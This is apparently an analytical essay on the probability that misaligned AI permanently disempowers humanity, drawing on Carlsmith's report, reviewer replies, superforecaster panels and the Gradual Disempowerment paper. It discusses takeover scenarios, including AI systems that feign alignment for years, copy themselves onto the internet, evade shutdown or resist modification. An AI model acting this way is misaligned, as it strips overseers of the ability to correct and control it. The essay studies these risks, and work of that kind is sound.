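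The study defined catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that leaves either the human population under a million or the world economy under $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. It would not count a future in which AI systems permanently disempowered humanity but kept people fed. So the gap of roughly 20 points between the groups does not measure disagreement about disempowerment. One worried participant lowered their estimate because they had moved some probability to takeovers that fall short of the definition.

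Another question was closer to Carlsmith's fifth claim. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, with as much power over people as people have over other species. The median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics therefore expected people to stay in charge for several centuries after machines surpass them at most mental work. The Forecasting Research Institute says it still needs to investigate why they expect such a long gap. The reason is probably the most important thing to know about the sceptics' view of disempowerment, because someone who expects humans to stay in control for that long has no reason to give a high probability for 2070.

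### What would have changed their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes that people could check by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the gap between them by about 5 percent on average, from 22.7 points to 21.5.

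The figure is so small partly because the average includes the chance that nothing happens. As an example of a relatively informative question, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of some warning sign. If the sign appears, the sceptic's estimate rises to about 3.4 percent, still far below a worried participant's 25 percent. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to about 0.4 percent.

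The institute also points out that people who disagree this much are unlikely to have a single question that would settle the matter, because if they did, they would already disagree less. One crux that mattered a lot to each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Giving weight to peers' views is reasonable if they are well informed, but two groups who mostly trust their own members could keep disagreeing for a long time.

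The sceptics said they wanted evidence in the form of real demonstrations of harmful power-seeking and other dangerous abilities. Carlsmith's fourth claim assumes that AI power-seeking has already caused a trillion dollars of damage. A sceptic who accepts that assumption, as instructed, should therefore be far more worried at the disempowerment step than in general. The Good Judgment panel's estimate of 5 percent for this step is higher than its 1 percent for the overall risk, but it is still very low for a world in which harmful power-seeking has already been demonstrated.

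### Whether Carlsmith should have moved further

When the Good Judgment results came out in October 2023, Carlsmith said he had moved somewhat towards the panel's estimates, but not heavily. He said he hadn't moved further mainly because the written reviews hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how far to defer to bare numbers on long-range questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does.

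The first reason is weaker than it looks, and Carlsmith partly concedes why. Most of these arguments depend on how much weight to give considerations that everyone already knows about. Good forecasters may be better at this weighing without being able to write down how they do it, so an unconvincing written review could still end in a good estimate.

His doubt about long-range questions has more support. Most of the evidence that superforecasters are accurate comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one large comparison by Good Judgment, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Tetlock and others have found that experts can beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some kinds of question, but much less accurately than over two. The disempowerment question runs to 2070 and applies only if four other things happen first, which is about 10 percent likely by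 the panel's medians. If humanity is disempowered, there may also be nobody able to score the forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* now provides some direct evidence on AI questions too. Across the 38 tournament questions that had resolved, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent probability to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and experts had given it 24.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of that happening by then.

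That record counts against superforecasters' judgement about how fast AI will improve. This matters mainly for the first claim, where the Good Judgment panel's estimate was already higher than Carlsmith's. It affects the fifth claim indirectly, because someone who expects slow progress will also expect people to have plenty of time to fix things between failures, which is a reason to give disempowerment a low probability.

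Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change. That rule is hard to beat over a few years, because most things don't change much, but it is a poor guide to a world in which misaligned AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth claim is partly about how governments, companies and the public react to a disaster, though, and superforecasters know more about that than most AI researchers do. The institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, so the scores aren't evidence for either side.

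Lack of AI knowledge doesn't seem to explain the low estimates in the Good Judgment panel. Its ten AI experts had a median of 13.5 percent for disempowerment in the first round, compared with 10 percent for the eleven non-experts. On high-impact failure, the experts' median was much lower than the non-experts', at 13.5 percent against 40 percent. For both steps together, the experts' median was about 0.7 percent and the non-experts' was 5 percent. These groups are tiny, but the people who knew more about AI were if anything less worried. In the 2022 tournament, however, AI experts were more worried than superforecasters, so the comparison depends a lot on which experts you ask.

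Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, some of them superforecasters, published estimates in 2022. Most members had read or at least skimmed Carlsmith's report, and they had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. They put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, with individual answers from 3 to 91.5 percent. Assuming AGI by 2070, they put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 38 percent, about six times the Good Judgment panel's 6 percent. Some of that gap exists because Samotsvety's question covered every kind of AI-caused catastrophe.

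Recruitment probably explains more of it. Samotsvety found some members through social connections and had more people from effective altruism, the movement where much of the concern about AI risk developed. Lifland, a Samotsvety founder, was also among the most worried of the commissioned reviewers. The five members who hadn't been highly engaged in the movement before joining gave lower figures of 14 and 23 percent. Those are still well above Good Judgment's, so people with good forecasting records can study the same report and reach very different estimates.

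Carlsmith's remaining reason, that he had already taken the disagreement into account, is fair up to a point. He accepts that if higher numbers from the panel would have made him more worried, lower ones must make him less worried. How much less depends on how strongly he expected lower numbers. Suppose he had been 80 percent sure that the panel's estimate would be below his, and would have raised his own by four points if it wasn't. To be consistent, he should then lower his estimate by one point if the panel's was below it. He made no forecast in advance, but thinks he would have expected lower numbers.

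That reasoning works better for his overall risk estimate than for the disempowerment step. The panel was not lower than him on every claim, and an eightfold gap on one claim is more specific than a general expectation that others worry less. But the commissioned reviewers had disagreed with him in the other direction, so a person who knew both sets of answers could reasonably leave the number near 40, though with less confidence.

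### Recent panels and what they ask

Large surveys from 2025 and 2026 cover deaths and financial damage rather than who ends up in charge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. The median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62 percent. That damage threshold is much lower than Carlsmith's $1 trillion, and the question also counts accidents and deliberate misuse.

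The institute also asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 10 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, meaning that AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work, and at 2 percent if progress is slow. The chance of disempowerment could be higher or lower than these figures, because they include catastrophes such as a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus and exclude a takeover without deaths.

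*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study with 272 experts in late 2025, looked less far ahead and got far more alarming answers. Assuming business as usual, the experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one of the 18 catastrophes would be about 85 percent. The risks surely overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but the institute's experts and superforecasters gave only a one-in-four chance by 2031 to an event with a similar threshold for financial losses and a far lower threshold for deaths. The experts in the 2025 study also expected the worst harms to come from sources such as dangerous capabilities, weapons, competition and the concentration of power, all of which can cause harm even when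 AI systems do what their owners want.

In the 2026 survey, the forecasters' written reasons are closer to Carlsmith's fifth claim than the survey questions are. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments to adopt protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

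## How the wording and the conditional structure shift the numbers

The surveys of 2025 and 2026 asked about deaths and money, so their answers don't match Carlsmith's. His reviewers all estimated the probability of the same claim about permanent disempowerment, but they didn't all interpret it the same way. They also had to assume that four other things had already happened, which is hard to do.

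### What counts as disempowerment

Garfinkel thought the claim obviously covered worlds where AI systems kill everybody, or where an all-AI government persecutes people and takes no input from them. He was unsure about other cases, and found it hard to give a probability partly because he couldn't picture what the world would look like or how the AI systems would use their power.

Carlsmith replied that those cases were close to what he mostly imagined, but that he also counted a gentler one, in which AI systems don't persecute anyone and just leave people without resources or opportunities. His rough test is how much of the future's resources humans direct, compared with how much they could have directed. By that test, even ten billion people living comfortably on Earth would seem to count as disempowered if AI systems had taken the rest of the galaxy.

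Garfinkel then raised a case from the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes a world run by "ems", software copies of human brains. He saw arguments for and against calling this disempowerment. Carlsmith tends to regard literal copies of people as human for this purpose, in which case humans would still be in charge. If they aren't human, he thought the answer depended on how intentional the change was. People might make mutually beneficial trades with the ems, and the ems could end up with all the power even though most people, on reflection, wouldn't have wanted that. Carlsmith called this an edge case that could well matter in practice.

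Garfinkel's other case was a benign dictator, an AI system that cares about human welfare and governs pretty well but resists attempts to shut it down or modify it. He wasn't sure this would disempower humanity if the typical person had about as much freedom as today. Carlsmith was inclined to say it wouldn't, as long as people could still direct lots of resources as they liked. That is a slightly odd use of "disempower", since nobody could vote the system out.

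In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales divides disempowerment into domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. AI systems dominate people if they hold illegitimate power over them. A basketball coach has power over a team but doesn't disempower the players, because they have agreed to it. AI systems incapacitate people by taking away the means to build a decent life, such as food, shelter and social ties. They disenfranchise humanity if humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

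The benign dictator disenfranchises people and arguably dominates them, but leaves them able to live well. Carlsmith's test is closest to disenfranchisement. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI systems, and that the case for expecting such systems is still speculative. A reviewer who imagined people starving could therefore reasonably give a lower probability than one who imagined a well-fed population with no say in anything.

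Aschenbrenner, who mostly left mild takeovers out of his 20 percent, thought people would fight hard against an AI system with terrible goals and probably win. He compared the typical successful takeover to a political party you dislike coming to power. Carlsmith thought that in most worlds where the first five claims are true, people would badly want to stop what was happening but be unable to. He also doubted that slightly wrong goals would lead to a tolerable future, because a powerful system pursuing something unrelated to human values would leave little room for those values.

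The voluntary handovers of power that Levinstein wanted Carlsmith to discuss don't strictly satisfy the fifth claim, which concerns power that AI systems gain in ways their designers didn't intend. In practice, voluntary handovers and unintended gains are hard to tell apart. Carlsmith asked Aschenbrenner to imagine superintelligent chimpanzees that work for humans but want food and entertainment for themselves. The chimpanzees could end up with a lot of power without deceiving anyone, because they would be so profitable that some people would use them despite knowing the danger.

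A reader named Matthew raised a harder case in a comment on Carlsmith's later essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem*. In his scenario, AI systems with alien goals gradually and legally gain most of the wealth and political power, while humans thrive and mostly regard the systems as people. Humans lose nearly all their share of influence, but it isn't clear that any AI system has done anything wrong.

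Like Tarsney, Garfinkel thought people might be wrong to keep power from AI systems. He suggested that humans might enslave them, or keep their numbers far below what would be morally ideal, in which case losing control by accident could be better than keeping it. These are reasons to lower the probability of the sixth claim but not the fifth, because humanity would be disempowered whether or not it deserved to be.

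A reviewer who counts a mild scenario as disempowerment should give a higher estimate for the fifth claim and a lower one for the sixth. Multiplying the two estimates removes most of the effect of that choice. The product is 38 percent for Carlsmith, 10 for Aschenbrenner, 40 for Tarsney, 93 for Kokotajlo and about half a percent for Thorstad. The Good Judgment panel's medians multiply to 2 percent, which is proportionally further from Carlsmith's product than the panel's 5 percent for the fifth claim is from his 40. Different definitions could account for a gap like the one between Aschenbrenner's 20 percent and Carlsmith's 40 on that claim, but they can't explain most of the disagreement.

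### Assumptions that are easy to drop

Carlsmith's 40 percent is conditional on his first four claims all being true, which he thinks is about 14 percent likely. Somebody who agreed with him about everything but forgot to assume those claims would write about 5 percent instead.

The Good Judgment panel's final median for disempowerment is also 5 percent. Most of the superforecasters probably did take at least some of the earlier claims as true. Their medians for the first five claims multiply to about 0.5 percent, so if they had forgotten to assume those claims, they should have answered roughly that, a tenth of what they gave.

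The 2070 deadline also matters. If AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage in 2035, things have 35 years to get worse, but only two if the damage comes in 2068. Someone who expects APS systems to arrive late should therefore give a lower number, even if they think a takeover is nearly certain eventually. Kokotajlo's 95 percent fits with his even odds on APS systems by 2030. Wallace's 75 percent is more surprising, because he gave such systems only a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2070, and if they did, it would presumably be near the end of the period. He may have expected a quick takeover, or not thought much about the date.

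Garfinkel also asked whether he should imagine AI systems eroding human control little by little over the years or a single disaster that ends it. Carlsmith said he would like to be clearer about this himself. He put most weight on two possibilities. In one, some AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. In the other, misaligned systems all over the world gain power in different ways within perhaps five years, without a coordinated rebellion. He was more optimistic about slower versions because people would have time to notice and respond. His 40 percent is thus mostly about a fairly quick loss of control, and a reviewer who pictured decades of erosion was estimating the probability of a different scenario.

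### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares thought that splitting the argument into steps had made Carlsmith's total too low. People don't like to sound overconfident, so they tend to give each step a moderate probability, and the total shrinks with each added step. Three steps at 50 percent each give 12.5 percent, and six give about 1.6 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between these, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps.

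His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had named this the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast that Donald Trump was unlikely to win the Republican nomination because he would have to get through a series of stages.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, though. A commenter on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, used the name "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the belief that it is invalid. The commenter said the real mistakes are treating optional stages as required and failing to imagine a world in which the earlier stages have already happened. Disempowerment isn't optional, because every story about AI taking over includes it. So if the fallacy made Carlsmith's fifth number too low, he must not have taken the first four claims seriously enough.

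Soares argued that if the first few items on a list come true, some underlying cause is probably at work, and it will probably make the later ones come true as well. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. In a competent world, alignment failure, a huge disaster and a permanent loss of control each have a 20 percent chance. In an incompetent world, each has an 80 percent chance. Before anything has happened, each event is 50 percent likely, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent. But once the first two events have occurred, the odds are 16 to 1 that the world is incompetent, so the third is about 76 percent likely. The correct probability of all three is 26 percent.

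The same calculation works with the reviewers in place of the two worlds. I left out the computer scientist, whose answers are incomplete, and used Soares's quick six-claim list. If the remaining eleven reviewers are equally likely to be right, their average for disempowerment is 59 percent. Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the first four claims were fairly likely to all come true, while Thorstad thought this nearly impossible. If the claims do come true, you should trust those three more and Thorstad much less. Weighting each reviewer by the probability they gave to the first four claims raises the average to 81 percent. Being right about timelines may not make someone a better judge of what happens after a disaster, and using only their answers on alignment difficulty and high-impact failure as weights gives 74 percent.

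Adding the superforecasters lowers the estimate. If, as a crude approximation, 21 of them join the group and each holds the panel's final medians, the plain average is 24 percent and the weighted average is 43 percent. With or without them, taking the earlier claims seriously raises the estimate by about 20 points, which supports Soares. But the choice of whose opinions to include changes the estimate by 35 points or more.

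In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith agreed that something might link the steps. His main candidates were a fast or concentrated take-off, a generally incompetent response by civilisation, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about AI. But he saw no obvious connection between how hard alignment is and either how soon the systems arrive or how well the world responds.

He also thought that some arguments do have many separate parts. Multiplying is the right way to work out how unlikely you are to win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning during a shark attack. Even then, if you won the lottery just before New Year's Day, that would be a reason to take whoever predicted the sequence more seriously. He advised finding whatever links the steps and making it a separate step. Someone forecasting the Republican nomination could have asked directly whether Trump was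 an unusually effective campaigner. For the disempowerment step, a reader could make separate estimates for fast and slow take-off, then ask how much more likely a fast one is in a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage.

Garfinkel later said he had been a little surprised that his answers implied a total of only 0.4 percent, because he would have guessed a couple of percent. He was open to the idea that having so many steps had biased him downwards, even if the argument really does need that many. His fifth answer can't be the main reason his total was so low, because raising it from 30 percent to 100 would have brought the total to only about 1.4 percent.

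### Listing what has to go right

Soares also objected that Carlsmith's argument treated catastrophe as requiring every step to go wrong, and survival as requiring only one to go right. A list of conditions for survival is just as easy to write. Perhaps humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that deals with alignment competently. Someone trying to be modest might give these 50, 75 and 60 percent, which makes survival only 22.5 percent likely. Soares used these numbers to illustrate the form of the argument, not as his own estimates. He thinks people should write out both versions and reconcile them.

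Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival requires all three conditions. For instance, a research community that isn't very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem. If humanity has even a one-in-three chance of surviving when at least one condition is missing, its overall chance of survival rises from 22.5 percent to 48 percent.

Lifland's board-game idea of "win conditions" also starts from survival. In his example of a fairly safe position, the main developers agree to slow down, aligned AI systems that fall short of APS watch for dangerous ones, and researchers use the time to work on alignment. He thinks people avoid very high probabilities because such numbers feel overconfident, but they may be reasonable when any one of many actors could deploy the system that takes over. If 20 independent developers are each 95 percent likely never to deploy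 such a system, the chance that none does is only 36 percent.

Carlsmith objected that this would bring in too many other things. Lifland answered that people can ask which states are stable enough to avoid catastrophe without asking whether those states are good in other ways, and he seems right.

The idea is especially relevant to the fifth claim, because Carlsmith's notion of correction already requires people to stop misaligned power-seeking and keep it from happening again. After a trillion-dollar disaster, they would have to do this wherever someone could build a dangerous system. Anyone who imagined one rogue system against the rest of the world should raise their estimate. However, the claim covers only the years up to 2070. If people contained one disaster after another until then, the claim would be false even if they never reached a safe state.

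A list of things that must go right can mislead people as badly as a list of things that must go wrong. In *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a pessimist called Doomimir argues that perhaps two dozen things will change once AI systems become too strong to correct, and that humans won't get everything right on the first try. His friend Simplicia asks whether this is also the multiple stage fallacy. With a 95 percent chance of handling each change, the chance of handling all 24 is 29 percent. If the true chance of handling them all were 90 percent, you would have to give each change 99.6 percent to reach it, and few people would dare to give estimates that high. The same objection applies to the 20 developers. Their chances of success aren't independent if they all use the same alignment method, since it might work for all of them or for none.

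*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In a review, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five stages and put the chance of AI systems killing or disempowering humanity at 2.6 percent. He said he avoided the multiple-stage fallacy by assuming at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed.

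Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the blogger's use of a general sense of uncertainty to estimate each step. If you did the same for every year of the next century, and gave humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each, you would get a 63 percent chance of doom. He also thought the five stages left out some routes to disaster, such as people gradually losing influence, or a single rogue system holding humanity hostage with a biological weapon while nearly all the others behaved well.

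The blogger's last two stages cover roughly the same ground as Carlsmith's fourth and fifth claims. He gave a 60 percent chance that people would catch dangerous AI systems and shut them down, and a 20 percent chance that the remaining systems would be unable to defeat humanity. If alignment fails, that leaves a 32 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 26 percent for Carlsmith's two claims together. The blogger's total is low mainly because he gives only a 9 percent chance that alignment fails, so Harms's criticism of the total has little bearing on the disempowerment step.

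The commenter who defended multiplication also made a point that does apply to it. We should expect a development team that keeps fixing problems only after they occur to be less likely to prevent the next one than a team that prevents problems while the stakes are low. If Carlsmith's fourth claim is true, developers have already failed to prevent a very expensive problem, so anyone estimating the fifth claim should doubt that they will prevent the next one. A history of successful repairs would be some reason to expect that they could fix the next one too, as long as people can still make repairs after it happens.

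## Whether competition among many AI systems would keep humans in power

Aschenbrenner expected people to be able to make repairs even after a trillion-dollar disaster, because other AI systems, companies and armies would surround a dangerous AI system, and most of them would have reasons to stop it. This is a large part of why he put the probability of disempowerment at 20 percent. Carlsmith added replies in the text of the review, and the review and replies together cover the question in more depth than his report does.

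### States and companies as a precedent

Aschenbrenner sees human society as a collection of "depraved agents" (people, companies and nations) that keep each other in check by competing. He offers China as roughly the worst misaligned agent one could describe, since it has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and probably seeks power. He worries about China a good deal, but it hasn't taken over the world. Amazon is also very powerful and doesn't fully share humanity's goals, yet society more or less directs it towards things people want. He starts from the assumption that similar pressures would restrain AI systems with bad goals.

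He says the reply that an AI system could be much smarter than any state or company tends to assume that one system gets far ahead of everything else. He agrees that "we are doomed" if somebody in a garage could suddenly build an advanced APS system in a world like today's. But he expected APS systems to come well after human-level language models and very capable narrow AI, so people would have plenty of other AI to use against a rogue system. He thought the long-range planning that APS systems need was much harder to achieve than the abilities of those earlier systems, and he gave APS systems only a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2070. With Carlsmith's timelines, his overall risk estimate would have been 1.3 percent instead of 0.5 percent.

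His optimism therefore depends on the narrow tools arriving before systems that can plan strategically. If both appear at about the same time, the defenders will have much less time to build up their advantage.

### Why Carlsmith compares humans to chimpanzees

In his report, Carlsmith compares humans' position among AI systems to that of chimpanzees among humans. Competition among humans has never given chimpanzees any power, and competition among AI systems might not give people any either.

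He gives a toy example in which several very powerful AI systems dominate the world, each trying to get as many clicks as possible on a different website. The systems are about equally strong, so they hold each other in check, but humans and the institutions that work for them can't compete with any of them. The balance of power is real, but people have no part in it, and the systems use the future to produce clicks.

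Aschenbrenner therefore has to show both that there will be many powerful rivals and that humans, with whatever they control, will remain among them.

Carlsmith's report describes three weaknesses in the chimpanzee analogy. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. A single human without education or tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so human power owes a lot to culture and technology as well as intelligence. And chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI systems. This last difference is the most encouraging, but it is less reassuring here than at the start of the argument, because the fifth claim assumes that people have already lost control of some systems.

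The comparison with China and Amazon is also weak because both consist of people. Carlsmith notes that human abilities limit human organisations, and human values guide them, in ways that would not apply to a company with no humans in it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) develops this idea. Companies need workers, who can strike, and customers, who can go elsewhere. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police, and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. So rivalry may be only part of what restrains Amazon and China. They may also be restrained by their dependence on human cooperation, which a company run entirely by AI systems wouldn't have.

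### Two ways for people to stay competitive

People might learn to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways and can keep up with the ones that do. Carlsmith thinks this would be great if possible, but he worries about the "alignment tax", the extra cost or lost capability that comes with making a system safe.

Levinstein asked for more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems, which depends heavily on the alignment tax. Suppose aligned systems start with nine times the resources of misaligned ones, and their resources grow by 10 percent a year. If the misaligned systems' resources grow by 20 percent a year, they catch up after about 25 years. At 50 percent, they catch up after about seven. If both sides grow at the same rate, the nine-to-one advantage lasts indefinitely. In practice, the stronger side could use its early advantage to shut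 down the other side's systems, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner expects.

The earlier claims don't settle this balance. The third is that safe systems are much harder to build, not that they are impossible, and the fourth is only that *some* deployed systems seek power. Both could be true whether nine-tenths of the most capable systems are well behaved or none are. Reviewers who pictured different proportions would naturally give different probabilities for the fifth claim.

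If nobody can align APS systems, people might still stay competitive through AI tools that don't plan, control of computing power, and the armies they already own. They might also get useful work out of misaligned systems by controlling their incentives. Carlsmith calls these measures mostly "a temporary fix", because the advantages shrink as the most advanced systems improve. He thinks his main disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about how much the fix achieves.

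A temporary fix could be enough if people use the time well. Aschenbrenner imagines that after a frightening incident, governments ban the dangerous systems for a while and researchers use narrower AI to solve alignment. Carlsmith agrees that weaker systems could help researchers find a lasting solution, and calls this a key way things could go well. He is more doubtful about a worldwide ban on a profitable industry. There may also be few systems capable enough to frighten the whole world into a ban but too weak to take over.

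Carlsmith's pessimism about these other advantages depends on an explicit assumption that planning and strategic awareness make a system better at things that bring power, such as science or persuasion. He finds this highly plausible, but says it would be "a big source of comfort" if it were false. If narrow tools could do military research and cyberdefence just as well, people could defend themselves without relying on systems that might turn against them.

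In his replies to Garfinkel, Carlsmith added that he defines advanced capability by today's standards, so a system that would be formidable now might gain little power when it is eventually built.

### Failing alike without conspiring

Aschenbrenner found it implausible that many different AI systems would fail in the same way. He thought the pessimists needed a story in which AI systems behave well in testing and for years after deployment, so countries come to trust them and hand over more and more control, including control of their armed forces. After ten years, the systems announce that they were only pretending. For this to work, he said, China and the United States would have to put the same or very similar systems in charge of their militaries, or their different systems would have to cooperate from the start. But each government would have strong reasons to make sure its own system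 fought the other's.

Carlsmith replied that this story combines three things that can happen separately: many systems may be misaligned, many may deceive people, and the systems may collaborate. He finds widespread misalignment very plausible because if nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. If misalignment is widespread, he also expects widespread deception, but each system could deceive people for its own reasons, without any agreement among them. He thinks the systems could collaborate, but his argument doesn't assume it.

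The common cause makes it much more likely that every developer fails. Suppose ten developers each have an even chance of producing a misaligned system. If the outcomes are independent, all ten fail about one time in a thousand. If all ten use the same method, and it works for everyone or no one, they all fail half the time. Real developers fall somewhere in between, since they borrow some of each other's techniques but not all.

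But independence also makes at least one failure more likely, which worried Lifland. Aschenbrenner finds variety reassuring because the systems that work can deal with those that don't. Who is right depends on the balance Levinstein asked about, that is, whether a few misaligned systems can defeat many aligned ones.

Carlsmith also suspected that Aschenbrenner assumed people would reverse every seizure of power short of a world takeover, which Carlsmith himself doesn't assume. An AI system might copy itself onto the internet and quietly start making money, or persuade a company to act on its behalf. He imagines that people might never fix such cases and would live with them as they do with many other problems. AI systems could gain a large share of power in that way without any of them making a dramatic move.

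### Whether the systems would bargain

If there are many actors and take-off is slower, Carlsmith expects complicated trading and bargaining between humans and misaligned systems that are not yet overwhelmingly powerful. He doesn't expect all the AI systems to unite against humanity, which he finds comforting.

The standard economic reason to expect bargaining is that fighting wastes things both sides want. Suppose humans and an AI system are competing over something worth 100. A fight would destroy 20 of it, and the winner would take the rest. If both sides think the AI system would win nine times out of ten, it expects to get 72 from fighting and the humans expect 8. Avoiding the fight saves the other 20, so they can divide the 100 in a way that gives each side more than it expects from fighting.

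The deal breaks down if the two sides disagree about who would win. If the humans think the odds are even, they expect 40 from a fight. The AI system wants at least 72, so the two sides want at least 112 between them, and there is only 100 to divide. People have had plenty of practice judging the strength of other countries but would have very little judging the strength of an AI system.

Carlsmith also doubts that deals to share power would last. Bargaining among AI systems may not help humans either, since two of the click-maximising systems could reach a stable agreement to divide the world's computers between them.

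Carlsmith's later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and by many different routes. Without that assumption, a system deciding whether to seek power faces more complicated trade-offs. A system with many strong rivals would rarely have an easy route to taking over, so competition could discourage some misaligned systems from trying, which supports Aschenbrenner's side. But rivals deter a system from harming humans only if they have some reason to object to the harm.

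### Losing influence without any AI rebelling

Kulveit and colleagues think competition itself could disempower people. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how humans might lose control of the economy, culture and government without a sudden leap in AI capability or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. They argue that these institutions serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and workers have received roughly 60 percent of national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Some governments that rely on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens are less responsive to them, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that the same would happen to governments that rely on taxing AI companies.

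Once AI systems can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, every organisation has a reason to use fewer humans. A company that keeps human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its defence may fall behind its neighbours. The paper concludes that those who resist this pressure will eventually lose out to those who give in.

Institutions might correct each other, as when voters tell governments to protect jobs, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that their influence on each other can also be harmful. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same, and the more workers they replace, the more money they have to do it with. Relying on a healthy institution to fix a damaged one can also overburden the healthy one. If people lose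 their wages and live on government payments, for example, they depend on the government continuing to care what they think.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, defended its argument in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Wiblin asked why people wouldn't just get rich, since humans would own the AI systems and collect the profits. Duvenaud compared them to the English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening. They mostly missed out on the new wealth and, as he understands it, ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. He thinks humans could similarly be the nominal owners of an economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's without running it or contributing to it, and he isn't sure anyone would keep respecting their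 property rights.

He also concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't keep a small share of the income forever. That might not help the optimists' argument, because people living comfortably on a tiny share of a vast economy would seem to count as disempowered by Carlsmith's test.

Most of this falls outside the fifth claim, though, as voluntary handovers do, because Duvenaud argues that humans could lose control even if every AI system does exactly what its operator wants. Someone persuaded by *Gradual Disempowerment* should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that humans lose power by *some* route, but they needn't raise their estimate for the fifth claim by the same amount.

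They might still raise it a little. By the time misaligned systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, people may already have handed most work to machines. Strikes, boycotts and refusals to follow orders would then be much less effective, including against the misaligned systems. Duvenaud thinks humanity will most likely get some way along the gradual path and then fail at alignment or face a much faster takeover. He estimates a 70 to 80 percent chance that much of what humanity values is destroyed by 2100.

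### The critics of gradual disempowerment

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It argues that giving decisions to an aligned AI system could be good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and a better decision-maker acting for them could increase their effective control. It adds that a gradual problem leaves time to understand and respond to it, with help from powerful AI systems as long as they are not severely misaligned.

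The essay's optimism applies to a world of obedient AI systems, but the fifth claim assumes serious misalignment. A reader can therefore share that optimism and still have no reason to lower Carlsmith's 40 percent.

Aschenbrenner argued in his review that society tends to be too cautious about new technology, regardless of competition. In 2020 no country ran human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. He thought such trials could have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by six months or more and given the first country to use them a huge competitive advantage. The United States also suspended one vaccine over extremely rare side effects while a new variant was spreading. Carlsmith found this argument helpful but pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, as an example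 in the other direction. In his report, he also notes that drug companies compete fiercely without always sacrificing safety, possibly because of regulation and the threat of lawsuits.

The vaccine example shows that countries can pass up a large advantage for a year, but it is weaker evidence that they could do so for decades. A country that got its vaccines six months late recovered from the delay, but one that fell six months further behind each year in an AI-run economy might not.

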